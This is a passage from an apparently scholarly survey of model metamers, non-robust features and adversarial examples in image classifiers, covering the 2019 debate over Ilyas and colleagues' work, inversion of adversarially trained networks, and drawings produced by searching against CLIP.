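The correlation between the two sets of activations was usually close to 1, and the small differences in how well the search had worked didn't predict which metamers people recognised, so poor matching doesn't explain the result. Training with labels doesn't explain it either. People did nearly as badly on late-stage metamers from four self-supervised networks, which learn without labels, mostly by giving similar internal codes to different crops of the same photograph. Two speech-recognition networks gave a similar result with sounds, when people had to pick the word they heard from a list of 793.

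Scoring well on the usual measures of similarity to the brain didn't make a network's metamers much more recognisable either. Three of the first five networks ranked first, second and fourth at the time on a benchmark of how well networks predict the responses of neurons in monkeys. Across 26 vision networks, such scores had no significant correlation with how well people recognised the metamers. A network can apparently predict the brain's responses to ordinary photographs and still respond the same way to images that people can immediately tell apart.

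### What other networks made of them

People may have failed because networks share a way of processing images that people lack. To test this, Feather and colleagues gave each network's metamers to all the other networks, with the same images and 16 categories used for people. They averaged the accuracy of these other networks, which numbered about 28 in the vision experiments.

The other networks generally failed to recognise late-stage metamers from an ordinary ResNet-50 or from self-supervised networks. ResNet-50 itself put every one of its own late-stage metamers in the same category as the photograph. The invariances that made the images unrecognisable were therefore largely specific to one network. Feather and colleagues call these invariances idiosyncratic because they go beyond what the task requires and another network trained on the same task doesn't have them.

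Feather and colleagues also compared how often people recognised the metamers with how often other networks did, for each of 219 stages across the vision networks. They report that the two rates were closely correlated, at 0.86 or higher for both the vision and the sound networks. They suggest using a panel of networks to screen metamers before showing any to people.

Depth alone would produce a high correlation across stages, because early-stage metamers look like the original photographs and nearly everyone recognises them, while late-stage metamers often look like noise. Each point is also an average over many images, so the result doesn't show that people and networks recognise the same individual metamers. Comparing versions of the same network gives better evidence. In the later experiments with AlexNet and ResNet-50, changes in training or design that made a network's metamers clearer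 to people also made them clearer to other networks.

Firestone suggested that people fail on static because of limited eyesight. Other networks don't have that limit, yet they also fail on most late-stage metamers, so limited eyesight can't fully explain why people fail on these images. It could still explain why they fail on Dujmović and colleagues' static.

The link between people and other networks may not hold for finer distinctions. The 16 icons in Feather and colleagues' task are more like the random alternatives in Dujmović and colleagues' experiments than the lookalikes, which people found much harder. "Clock" and "elephant" are easy to tell apart by rough shape, so the task doesn't show whether people and networks would agree about more similar categories.

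People might also have private invariances, with each person's visual system ignoring a different set of changes. If so, private invariances would be normal in anything that recognises objects, rather than a fault of networks. Nobody can currently test this directly, because making a metamer requires access to the activations, which no one has for a human brain. Feather and colleagues think such invariances are probably avoidable, since several changes to their networks greatly reduced them.

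### Why drawings made with an ensemble can still transfer

One network's metamers can be unrecognisable to another even though seven held-out networks recognised White's tick, because the two tests measure different things. A metamer test checks whether other networks agree about whatever image the search happens to find among all those that match the photograph. A transfer test checks whether a search can find one image that many networks label alike. Other networks could fail to recognise most of the images that one network labels as a tick and still all recognise a few of them.

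The searches also change the picture in different ways. In the table, the last-stage metamer has a logit of 1.2 on its own classifier and −0.4 on the held-out one, while the highest-scoring picture has a logit of 6 on both. The metamer search stops adding evidence once the logit reaches 1.2, and it leaves unchanged anything that doesn't affect the first classifier. Some of what it leaves does affect the held-out classifier and can change its output. Maximising the score keeps adding evidence, some of which also raises the held-out classifier's logit.

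Matching several networks at once should remove many of the leftovers. If a search matches the logits of both four-pixel classifiers, it can no longer return (1, 0.6, 0, 0), but it can return (1, 0, 0.2, 0.8), which has a logit of 1.2 on both. A third classifier, which the search never used, calculates $4a - 2b + 2c - 4d$ and also gives this picture 1.2, the same logit it gives the typical member. This must happen here because the third logit is always twice the first minus the second. The picture (0, 0, 1, 0.6), which matches on the first classifier only, has a logit of −0.4 on the third. Real networks aren't exact mixtures of one another, so matching an ensemble should help less reliably with them.

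Lukas, Mueller and colleagues tried this with real networks in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025). Their search used one network for ten steps, then switched to the next, and went round the ensemble 4,000 times. One ensemble had four convolutional networks: AlexNet, ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and a newer design called ConvNeXt. The researchers matched activations at 20%, 50% and 80% of each network's depth, then ran the resulting images through around 25 networks outside the ensemble.

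Metamers from single networks became unrecognisable at the deepest stage, as in the 2023 study, but those from the convolutional ensemble stayed recognisable. The paper gives average accuracies of 48%, 55% and 42% for the early, middle and late stages, whereas late-stage metamers in most of the group's previous experiments had scored below 20%. The researchers also tried 100 random ensembles of two to ten networks, matched at the middle stage, and average accuracy on held-out networks was 75%.

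This is the closest thing to the one-network comparison missing from White's paper, and it supports the idea that an ensemble removes what is specific to each member. However, the test networks weren't entirely independent. They included adversarially trained versions of AlexNet and ResNet-50, both of which are in the convolutional ensemble, and nearly all were trained on ImageNet. The images are also metamers of photographs, so the benefit may not be the same size for ink drawings.

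The benefit also depended on the networks' design. An ensemble of four vision transformers failed to produce natural-looking or recognisable metamers at the late stage. Adversarially trained transformers produced natural-looking images, but held-out networks often mislabelled them. Lukas and colleagues describe the convolutional metamers as more human-like, but they based this on networks and image-quality measures and did not test people.

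Some images that match a photograph inside a single network may be easier to recognise than its metamers suggest. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) describes a gradient-free search for invariances and compares the resulting images with metamers. For the late layers of ordinary networks, other networks recognised these images far more often than metamers, even though the images were further from the original photographs. Feather and colleagues had already warned that their own search might not sample a network's metamers evenly. The two searches work very differently, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that late-stage metamers look noisy partly because of the search used to find them.

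### Networks with clearer metamers

Feather and colleagues found the largest improvement with adversarial training. This method repeatedly searches for a tiny change to each image that would mislead the network, then trains the network to give the altered image its original label. They tested three ResNet-50s and two AlexNets trained this way, and people recognised metamers from all five significantly better than those from the ordinary versions. Training with random changes of the same size didn't have this effect, so the improvement doesn't come just from seeing slightly noisy images.

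Other networks also recognised metamers from the adversarially trained ResNet-50s better. The researchers conclude that the training removed some of the private invariances, because if it had only replaced them with different ones, other networks would have recognised the new metamers just as poorly. People still recognised late-stage metamers less well than photographs in every version, so some private invariances remained.

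Across all the vision networks, those that were harder to mislead tended to have clearer metamers, with a correlation of 0.73. This was mostly because adversarially trained networks differed from the rest on both measures. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant.

A late-stage metamer is the reverse of an adversarial example, because people can distinguish it from the original but the network can't. A network that ignored every change people ignore would resist adversarial examples completely, but it could still ignore many changes that people notice.

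Two altered versions of AlexNet showed this in practice. An ordinary AlexNet shrinks its internal maps by skipping positions, which can turn a fine pattern into a false coarse one. One version, LowpassAlexNet, blurs the maps first to prevent this. The other, VOneAlexNet, begins with fixed filters modelled on the first visual area of the primate brain and adds noise to their responses during training. The two were about equally hard to mislead, both with small changes and with fooling images like those Nguyen and colleagues made. But people recognised LowpassAlexNet's metamers much better at the middle stages. Blurring made little difference at the final stages.

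Networks trained on photographs repainted in different artistic styles depend less on texture and more on shape, as people do, but their metamers were no clearer than those of ordinary networks. Networks that did better on unusual images, such as line drawings and silhouettes, did not produce clearer metamers either.

Adding a total variation penalty, which favours smooth images, and a limit on extreme pixel values made AlexNet's metamers somewhat easier for people to recognise, though still harder than those from the adversarially trained version. The penalty also made the activations harder to match, much as penalties lower the score in activation maximisation. With the penalty at its strongest, only two of 400 metamers from AlexNet's first stage passed the checks.

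Recognisable metamers aren't enough to show that a network sees as people do. A network that only copied its input from stage to stage would recognise nothing, yet its metamers would be perfectly clear, because only the photograph itself would match. Unrecognisable metamers are more informative, since they show that the network treats some images as the same when people don't.

### A search guided by people's answers

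All these experiments make images that match for a network and then test whether they also match for people. In *MAME*, Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2026) started with human perception instead, looking for the point at which people stop seeing a difference. They altered a photograph a little at a time, using each person's answers to set the size of the next change.

The researchers still took the directions of change from a network, an adversarially trained ResNet-50. They chose it partly because earlier work had found that its metamers came closest to matching human vision. At an early, a middle and a late stage of the network, they summarized an image's texture by measuring which filters tended to respond together across the whole image, ignoring where they responded. They then found the main ways this summary varied across 1,000 photographs and kept three per stage. This let them change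 a photograph in either direction along any of the three.

Eight people each completed 1,350 trials. In each trial, a person saw the original and the altered picture in random order, for 200 milliseconds each, then saw one of the two again and had to say which it was. Two correct answers in a row made the next change smaller, and a mistake made it larger. This procedure settles at the size of change that people detect about 71% of the time. The pictures appeared 4, 8 or 12 degrees to the side of where people were looking.

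People were least sensitive to changes based on the early stage. With pictures 4 degrees to the side, the average threshold was 50.7 units for the early stage, 0.51 for the middle and 0.17 for the late. Units from different stages aren't fully comparable, so the researchers also measured how much the just-noticeable pictures differed from the originals, using contrast and three other measures of similarity. By all four measures, the differences were largest for the early stage. Kamao and colleagues conclude that this network matches human vision less well at its early stage than at its later ones.

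This result doesn't necessarily contradict the 2023 one, in which late stages caused the trouble, because the two experiments measure different things. Feather and colleagues tested whether people still recognise a picture after changes that leave a network's activations almost the same. Kamao and colleagues tested whether people notice changes in directions where even a small step alters the activations. A late stage could respond to some changes that people see easily but not to many others that are just as easy to see. The tasks also differ, because people can notice that two pictures aren't identical without recognising what either one shows.

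The early-stage result may also come largely from how the researchers chose the directions. They derived one set from many photographs and applied it to all the pictures. They suggest that sensitivity at early stages of human vision may depend more on the particular image, in which case shared directions would suit those stages badly. The experiment used one network and eight people, so it mainly shows that the method works. The researchers note that the same search could use other kinds of feedback, such as which category a person puts the picture in, which would make it much more like the test with 16 icons.

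## Features that classifiers use and people overlook

Much of what makes late-stage metamers unrecognizable seems to be specific to one network. Small alterations to photographs often affect networks more broadly. An alteration that makes one network label a photograph of a dog as a plane may have the same effect on a second network with a different design, although people still see only the dog.

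Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that photographs contain faint patterns that people overlook but that predict the label, even on photographs a network hasn't seen before. Training favours anything that predicts the label, so separately trained networks are likely to learn many of the same patterns. An alteration that reverses one of these patterns can then mislead every network that learned it.

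### Useful features and robust ones

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function $f$ that turns a picture into a number, such as a measure of how furry it looks. They scale every feature so that it has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 across the data. With two labels, written $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label. For some $\rho$ above 0,

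$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,y \cdot f(x)\right] \geq \rho$$

A useful feature is also robust if it still agrees with the label on average after the most damaging change that the rules allow. For some $\gamma$ above 0,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x + \delta)\right] \geq \gamma$$

Here $\delta$ is the change to the picture, $\Delta(x)$ is the set of allowed changes, and $\inf$ gives the lowest value any of them can produce. The allowed changes are usually too small for people to notice. A useful but non-robust feature has $\rho$ clearly above 0 in the first test, but its agreement with the label falls below 0 in the second.

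A made-up example with two measurements shows how a fragile feature can be the better predictor. Let $u$ be the difference in brightness between the top and bottom of a picture. It is always 0.4 or −0.4, and its sign matches the label in 90% of pictures. Let $v$ be the strength of a faint stripe pattern. It is always 0.01 or −0.01, and its sign matches the label in every picture. An adversary may change each measurement by up to 0.05.

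| Scaled feature | Agreement with the label | Agreement after the worst change |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness, $u/0.4$ | 0.8 | 0.675 |
| Stripes, $v/0.01$ | 1 | −4 |

Ordinary training favours the stripes because they always predict the correct class, but the adversary can reverse them with a change that barely affects the brightness difference.

### Training on the wrong labels

To test whether real photographs contain such patterns, Ilyas and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, including cats, deer and dogs. The experiment had four steps:

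1. They trained an ordinary ResNet-50 on the photographs.
2. For each training photograph, they picked a target label and used up to 100 gradient steps to find a small alteration that made the network give that label.
3. They relabelled the altered photograph with the target, so a picture that people would call a cat might now carry the label "deer".
4. They trained a new network on these altered pictures alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with their correct labels.

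Each alteration moved a picture a straight-line distance of at most 0.5 in pixel space. Spread evenly over the picture's 3,072 numbers, an alteration of the maximum size changes each number by less than 1% of its brightness range.

In one version, the researchers chose the targets at random. In the other, the target was always the next class on the list, so cats became "deer" and deer became "dog". They also ran both versions on ImageNet photographs grouped into nine broad classes, such as "bird" and "insect".

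| Training pictures | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on nine ImageNet classes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The fixed rule gives the more striking result, because everything people can see in the training pictures is paired with the wrong label. A network that learned the visible features would call an ordinary deer a "dog". The new network gave the shifted label to 16.2% of the CIFAR-10 test photographs and the correct one to 43.7%, while guessing would be right 10% of the time. It had apparently learned the faint "deer" pattern that the alterations had added to pictures of cats, and the same pattern helped it to recognise real deer.

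A control experiment supports this reading. The researchers made the alterations with an adversarially trained network, whose answers rarely change when an image is altered slightly. The result reversed, and the new network gave the correct label to 5.8% of the test photographs and the shifted label to 65.5%.

On a separately collected set of similar photographs, the network trained with the fixed rule scored 44% and the one trained with random targets scored 55%. This suggests that the faint patterns are not just a peculiarity of CIFAR-10, the collection that supplied both the training photographs and the original test photographs.

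The researchers also built training pictures by matching a network's activations just before the logits, much as a metamer search does, starting each search from an unrelated photograph. When they used an ordinary network, the results tended to look like the unrelated photograph, yet a new network trained on them scored 87.7% on the ordinary test. When they started from noise instead, the score was 45.6%. Other trained networks usually fail to recognise late-stage metamers, so these pictures may mix patterns specific to the original network with shared ones that a new network can learn from thousands of examples.

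### From shared patterns to transfer

The relabelling experiment shows that small alterations can carry information that a separately trained network can use to classify ordinary photographs. This could explain why alterations transfer from one network to another, but the experiment doesn't directly show that it does.

Ilyas and colleagues trained networks of five designs on the fixed-rule pictures, which they had made with a ResNet-50. The designs that learned more from these pictures were also misled more often by the ResNet-50's alterations after ordinary training. The pattern also held when they counted only cases where the second network gave the intended wrong label, which is what transfer means for the drawings. However, they tested only five designs, and some other similarity to the ResNet-50 could explain both how much a design learned and how often it was misled.

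The experiment also doesn't show what the faint patterns look like, or how much a network relies on them when visible features point to the same answer. It tested only small alterations, whereas White's search could produce any drawing that the ink strokes could make. Because his prints kept their labels when photographed, non-robust features are a more natural explanation for static than for his print of a tick.

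### Errors that teach and errors that don't

In August 2019, the online journal Distill published several comments on the paper, with its authors' replies. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) argues that the random-target version may not fully rule out learning from visible features. An alteration towards "deer" might slightly strengthen a visible deer feature. Because random relabelling breaks the link between labels and the features already in the pictures, the new network could learn from even a slight addition.

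To measure this, Goh took ten simple features from a robust linear classifier and trained a new linear classifier on those features alone. It scored 23.5% on the ordinary test after training on the random-target pictures and 6.8% after training on the fixed-rule pictures, where guessing would score 10%. Goh compares the 23.5% with an accuracy of 88%, but that is the paper's result for the ImageNet classes. The CIFAR-10 accuracy is 63.3%, so the leak could explain a larger share of that accuracy than his comparison suggests.

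Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accept the concern in *Discussion and Author Responses* and say it was one of their reasons for including the fixed rule. Under that rule, the original visible features strongly favour the wrong label, and a slight addition can't outweigh them. Goh agrees that the fixed-rule result is more reliable, so the 43.7% is better evidence for non-robust features than the higher figure.

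*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) shows that a network can learn from wrong labels even when the images are unaltered. Wallace trained a ResNet-18 briefly, until it classified 63.1% of test photographs correctly, and had it label the 50,000 training photographs. He then trained a new network on only the 18,768 photographs that the first had mislabelled, keeping its wrong labels. The new network classified 49.7% of the test photographs correctly. In another version, a network trained on handwritten digits labelled pictures of clothing, so a dress might be labelled "8". A new network trained only on the clothing and these labels classified 91% of real digits correctly.

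Wallace concludes that the labels leak information about the network that produced them, and that the relabelling experiment is a special case of this. Engstrom and colleagues reply that the labels must be passing on features, as they had claimed, because the experiment also works between networks of different designs. If a half-trained network labels a horse on grass a "frog" because the picture is green, the next network learns from that label that green suggests frogs, which is often true.

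The fixed rule also limits how much Wallace's explanation can account for. In his experiments the labels came from a network, but under the fixed rule they depend only on the original class, so the second network can learn about the first only through the alterations. His results still show that learning from a network's mistakes is easier than it sounds, and that good test accuracy alone doesn't show that the training pictures contained the objects' own features in any ordinary sense.

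Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, made alterations that mislead one network and almost no others. He trained a target network and ten more of the same design from different random starting weights. His search looked for a small change that minimises

$$L(f, x, y_{\text{target}}) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x, y)$$

where $L$ is the error of a network for a given label, $f$ is the target network and the $f_i$ are the other ten. The first term pushes the target network towards the wrong label, and the second keeps the others on the correct one. White used an ensemble to keep what several networks respond to, while Nakkiran used one to remove it.

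He then tested the alterations on a newly trained network and used them to repeat the fixed-rule experiment. The table gives his results for two ways of limiting the size of a change.

| Alteration | Misleads the target network | Transfers to a fresh network | Network trained on the altered pictures: correct label | Same network: shifted label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, limited total length | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
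| Nakkiran's, limited total length | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |
| Ordinary, limit on each pixel value | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, limit on each pixel value | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |

Nakkiran's alterations mislead the target network as reliably as ordinary ones, but they rarely transfer to other networks, and a new network trained on them learns almost nothing about ordinary photographs. He calls them bugs, meaning faults of one classifier rather than patterns in the data. Alterations of both kinds exist, and the search method determines which kind is found.

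He also built a dataset that he argues has no non-robust features. Its pictures are almost entirely black or white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple classifier could tolerate changes of up to 0.9 in every pixel. But a ResNet-18 trained until it had memorised nearly all the labels, including the wrong ones, gave a different answer for almost every test picture after changes of 0.01.

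Ilyas and colleagues reply that they never claimed every adversarial example comes from a useful feature. They add that Nakkiran's result strengthens the link between transfer and learning, because networks don't learn from the alterations that don't transfer. That seems right. However, they say that networks trained with their fixed rule learned the faint patterns better than the visible features. In Nakkiran's repetition with ordinary alterations and a limit on each pixel value, networks learned the visible features better, by 40.4% to 23.7%. How much a new network relies on the faint patterns over the visible features therefore depends on the details of the attack and the training.

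Another objection is that the definition of a "useful, non-robust feature" also covers a mixture of a useful robust feature and a useless fragile one, as Goh (2019) points out in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*. In the example with two measurements, suppose a third, equally faint pattern is 0.01 or −0.01 at random. Adding its scaled value to the scaled brightness feature, then dividing by $\sqrt{2}$ to restore the variance, gives a feature whose agreement with the label is 0.57, falling to −3.06 after the worst change. This feature counts as non-robust, although everything useful in it comes from brightness.

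Engstrom and colleagues concede that their definition allows this but argue that the fixed-rule experiment rules it out as an explanation. An alteration would reverse only the useless part of such a mixture. The useful part would still indicate the original class, so a new network would learn to link it with the wrong label and do badly on ordinary photographs. Goh agrees that the experiment separates the two cases and says that finding a definition that also separates them is an open problem.

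### Inverting an adversarially trained classifier

If faint patterns make inversions unreadable, a network that can't rely on them should produce clearer pictures. Adversarial training aims to make such a network by minimising the average error after the worst small change:

$$\min_{\text{weights}} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\delta \in \Delta} L(x + \delta, y)\right]$$

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, trained ResNet-50s this way and inverted them without a generator or a penalty for unnatural pictures. To draw a class, they first calculated the average of its training photographs and how their pixel values vary together. They used these statistics to produce a random, blurry starting picture $x_0$ with roughly the right colours and layout. Gradient steps then searched for

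$$x = \arg\min_{\lVert x' - x_0 \rVert \leq \varepsilon} L(x', y)$$

which raises the confidence in label $y$ while keeping the picture within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the start. For ImageNet, $\varepsilon$ was 40 and the search took 60 steps. Adversarial training had used changes of length 3 at most, so the search could go about 13 times as far.

The paper shows randomly selected results, many of which look like rough photographs of the intended class. The same search turned sketches of animals into more realistic pictures and filled in missing parts of photographs. The ImageNet classifier used to make the pictures labeled only 45% of test photographs correctly, so a network can produce detailed pictures without being especially accurate.

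The paper includes no test with people. Its main measurement, the Inception Score, is higher when another classifier labels the pictures confidently. The pictures scored 259.0 on ImageNet, compared with 233.1 for BigGAN, a leading image generator at the time, and 331.9 for the training photographs. They did much worse than BigGAN on the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares generated pictures with real ones, scoring 36.0 to BigGAN's 7.4 (lower is better). Santurkar and colleagues explain the high Inception Score by noting that their pictures are essentially adversarial examples, which are known to transfer between classifiers. The score is therefore better evidence that the pictures transfer than that people can recognize what they show.

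The best evidence from people is Feather and colleagues' result for adversarially trained networks, but it is indirect because they tested metamers, not pictures made to maximise a label's score. The claim that people can recognise what these class pictures show rests mostly on looking at the published examples, not on a forced-choice test like the one used for the evolved images.

A readable picture can also reveal a feature that has little to do with the object. One adversarially trained classifier for horses and zebras seemed to associate horses with blue sky, so the search failed to turn a zebra into a plausible horse.

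### Clearer features or a better search

The pictures that Santurkar and colleagues started from already contained some information about the class. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) ran a cleaner comparison in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*. They used the same search on an ordinary ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained one, starting from noise or randomly chosen photographs and maximising single units in the layer just before the logits, with no penalty.

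The ordinary network's pictures often looked like the starting picture or contained patterns that were hard to make out. The adversarially trained network's pictures showed recognisable features, such as stripes, and a given unit's pictures showed the same feature even when the starting pictures differed. The test photographs that activated the unit most strongly also contained that feature, so it wasn't just an artifact of the search. Since the search was the same for both networks, the difference must come from the networks.

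A second experiment measured how much a picture must change before a network responds to it much as it would to an unrelated photograph. With the ordinary network, the search could closely match the photograph's activations while barely changing the picture, a shortcut that people can't read. With the adversarially trained network, the search found no such shortcut and could match the activations only when allowed to make changes much larger than any used in training.

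Ilyas and colleagues point out that penalties can hide patterns that the network uses but people can't read, so leaving out the penalties mattered. A readable picture from an ordinary network may therefore not show everything that raises its score.

But the comparison doesn't show that ordinary networks lack readable features. Suppose a classifier adds the two scaled features from the earlier example. Its logit is

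$$S = \frac{u}{0.4} + \frac{v}{0.01} = 2.5u + 100v$$

The gradient is 40 times as large for the stripes as for the brightness difference, so a search fills the picture with stripes, even though the classifier also uses brightness. Adversarial training would remove the stripes from the classifier's formula, because they do more harm than good under attack, and the same search would then change only the brightness. Preventing the search from drawing fine stripes would produce the same picture without retraining.

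Changing either the network or the search can make pictures readable. Fort and Whitaker change the search by using layers at many resolutions, and White does so by using strokes, which keep the search away from very fine patterns. The image-text models Fort and Whitaker used must already have responded to large, readable shapes. When inverting an ordinary network produces a noisy picture, this shows only that unreadable patterns were the easier way to raise the score.

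Researchers also disagree about what adversarial training changes. *MAGIC* (2022), which presents a method for making images by inverting a classifier, describes two explanations from earlier work. One is that the training teaches a network more high-level features. The other is that it keeps the gradients closer to the set of realistic images, so each step of a search is more likely to lead to another plausible picture. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) favours a version of the second explanation, based on robustness to changes that lead away from realistic images. The two explanations are hard to separate because when a network stops using faint patterns, its gradients also stop directing the search towards them.

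Methods other than adversarial training can also give readable results. *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* (2019) tested smoothed networks, which average a network's output over many copies of a picture with random noise added. Maximising a label's score on these networks also produced pictures that resembled the class. This supports a general link between robustness and readable pictures, but the averaging also changes the gradient that the search follows, which makes it harder to separate the network's contribution from the search's.

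The link between robustness and readable gradients seems to run in both directions. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, trained networks directly to have gradients that people can interpret, and the networks became harder to mislead. That would be surprising if readability were only a by-product of the search method.

*Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) gives another controlled comparison, in which a classifier's gradients steer a separate image generator. With the same random start and label, an adversarially trained classifier led to better pictures than an ordinary one. The generator probably supplied much of the realism, but it was the same in both cases, so it can't explain the improvement.

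### Later tests and newer designs

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are as useful as ordinary ones. It argues that if they were, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone. Non-robust features could still explain transfer between classifiers trained on the same labels, because a pattern only has to help with that task for both networks to learn it.

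*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) accepts both sides of the 2019 debate. It distinguishes alterations that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which seem to be blind spots specific to one set of weights. An explanation of transfer based on shared features would apply only to the first group.

The main experiments from 2019 used convolutional networks, mostly ResNets, and many used the small pictures of CIFAR-10. Vision transformers may not follow the same pattern. In Lukas and colleagues' experiments, adversarial training made the transformers' metamers look better but didn't make other networks agree on what the metamers showed.

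## Drawing with models trained on images and captions

An ImageNet classifier can score a picture only against its 1,000 labels, so White could use one to make a drawing of "a cello" but not of "a cello on a beach". Image-text models can score how well a picture fits any text, and since 2021 researchers and artists have used them to search for drawings that match whole sentences. Most have used CLIP, which OpenAI released that year.

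The wider choice of targets makes the results harder to test. If the target is the class "tick", the test is whether a held-out network ranks "tick" first. A sentence has no fixed list of alternatives to be ranked against, and most papers on these drawings show examples instead of counting successes.

### A score for any caption

CLIP consists of two networks. One turns a picture $x$ into a code $V(x)$, which is a list of numbers (512 of them in a common version). The other turns a caption $c$ into a code $T(c)$ of the same length. Training pulls the codes of matching pictures and captions together and pushes mismatched ones apart. The similarity score is the cosine of the angle between the two codes:

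$$\text{sim}(x, c) = \frac{V(x) \cdot T(c)}{\lVert V(x) \rVert \, \lVert T(c) \rVert}$$

The formula multiplies the two codes number by number, adds up the products, and divides the sum by both codes' lengths. If a caption has the code (3, 4) and a picture has the code (4, 3), the score is 24/25, or 0.96. Doubling the picture's code to (8, 6) leaves the score at 0.96, because the score depends only on the codes' directions. A search therefore can't raise the score just by scaling up the picture's code.

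The score also doesn't depend on any other caption, so a picture made to score highly for "a lighthouse in a storm" might fit "a ship in a storm" nearly as well. The same can happen when a search maximises a logit. To use CLIP as a classifier, someone has to supply the competing captions and compare their scores.

In practice, scores stay far below 1. Freiberger and colleagues note that even a picture and a caption that fit well score only about 0.3. Random noise scored roughly half that, between 0.12 and 0.18, against the titles of their ten famous paintings. The usual explanation for the low scores is a "modality gap", meaning that the codes of pictures and captions occupy separate regions. Freiberger and colleagues suspected that only very unusual pictures can get close to a caption's code. When they reduced the gap, their fooling images became less effective.

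CLIP may also make little use of word order. In *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?*, Kazemi, Chegini and colleagues (2024) inverted CLIP to produce a picture of a big dog chasing a small kitten, and got a big kitten chasing a small dog. One picture is weak evidence, but it fits an earlier finding that shuffling the words of a caption barely changes CLIP's score.

### CLIPDraw, step by step

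Frans, Soros and Witkowski (2021), in *CLIPDraw*, searched for drawings made of curves. Their program works as follows:

1. CLIP turns the caption into a code, which stays the same throughout.
2. The program scatters curves at random over a white canvas. Each curve has three to five control points, a thickness, a colour and a degree of transparency.
3. A renderer paints the curves as a grid of pixels.
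4. The program copies the picture several times. It gives each copy a random shift of perspective, then crops it at random and resizes the result.
5. CLIP scores every copy against the caption, and a gradient step adjusts the curves to raise the total.

Steps 3 to 5 repeat, typically for less than a minute on one graphics processor. The number of curves stays fixed. In the notation used for White's search, with $s$ for the strokes, $D(s)$ for the drawing and $t_k$ for the $k$-th random distortion, the goal is

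$$s^* = \arg\max_{s} \sum_{k} \text{sim}\big(t_k(D(s)),\, c\big)$$

White's system used random trial and could take days to produce one image. CLIPDraw is faster largely because its renderer lets a gradient pass from the pixels back to the curves. If a renderer paints each pixel either wholly black or wholly white, a small movement of a curve changes nothing, so CLIPDraw's renderer lets a curve partly cover the pixels on its edge. If a black curve covers 30% of a white pixel, the pixel's brightness is 0.7. If the edge then advances by a tenth of a pixel, the coverage rises to 40% and the brightness falls to 0.6. Because the brightness changes smoothly, the renderer can calculate how strongly each pixel depends on each of the curve's control points.

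CLIP's own gradient gives the effect of each pixel on the score. Multiplying the two and adding up over all the pixels gives the effect of moving a control point $p$:

$$\frac{\partial\, \text{sim}}{\partial p} = \sum_i \frac{\partial\, \text{sim}}{\partial x_i} \, \frac{\partial x_i}{\partial p}$$

The random distortions steer the search away from patterns that work from only one view. For example, CLIP might give a pattern 0.50 exactly as drawn but 0.15 on each distorted copy, and give a plain shape 0.28 on every copy. The search would choose the pattern without distortions but the shape with them.

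Frans and colleagues tested this by running the program without distortions, and the drawings scored highly but looked like nonsense. When they kept the distortions but let the program set each pixel freely instead of drawing curves, it produced interesting textures but no coherent shapes. In these examples, a readable drawing needed both the curves and the distortions.

The first of these results came from drawings made of 256 curves, which take roughly 2,800 to 3,800 numbers to describe, far fewer than the 150,528 in a pixel grid. The search still found drawings that CLIP scored highly but people couldn't read. So ink strokes alone probably don't explain why people can read White's drawings. His changes of lighting and viewpoint, or his use of several networks, may explain much of it.

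### Words, joggers and a painter at an easel

CLIP learned from captions of all kinds of pictures, so a drawing can score well with it in ways that would not help with an ImageNet label. The drawing for "Yeti taking a selfie" has letters resembling "Yeti" in one corner. The one for "Fast Food" has hamburgers and a McDonald's logo, but also two people running a race. The one for "A painting of a starry night sky" shows a night sky and a painter with a canvas, much as White's drawing of a cello included a cellist.

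Written words in a drawing complicate any test of recognition. If a drawing includes the word "Yeti", a person or another image-text model can identify the target without recognizing a yeti in the picture. Frans and colleagues could discourage lettering by subtracting 0.3 times the drawing's similarity to the phrase "Words and text", but they found that such negative captions often had little effect. Fort and Whitaker used the same method with the phrase "Optical Character Recognition".

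The number of curves controls how detailed the drawing is. With 16 curves, the Eiffel Tower was a few straight lines. With 32 or 64, it began to show a square base and scaffolding, and more curves added shading and a background. This resembles White's idea of simplification, but it shows only that fewer curves give a simpler drawing. Frans and colleagues don't report how the score changed with the number of curves, or whether another network recognised the simple towers more often than the detailed ones.

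They chose their example pictures to illustrate the behaviour they described, except in the comparison of methods. They did not test any of the drawings on people or on a second model.

### Evolved triangles

Tian and Ha (2021) made pictures from transparent triangles in *Modern Evolution Strategies for Creativity*. Each triangle takes ten numbers to describe: six for its corners, three for its colour and one for its opacity. Most of their pictures used 50 triangles, or 500 numbers. No triangle could be more than 10% opaque, so a solid patch of colour needed many overlapping triangles.

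Their search, like White's, needs only CLIP's scores, but it uses them more efficiently than simple random trial. It compares the scores of many random variations of the current picture to estimate which changes would raise the score, then moves the triangles accordingly. The renderer doesn't have to pass back a gradient, so the same search would work with almost any method of drawing.

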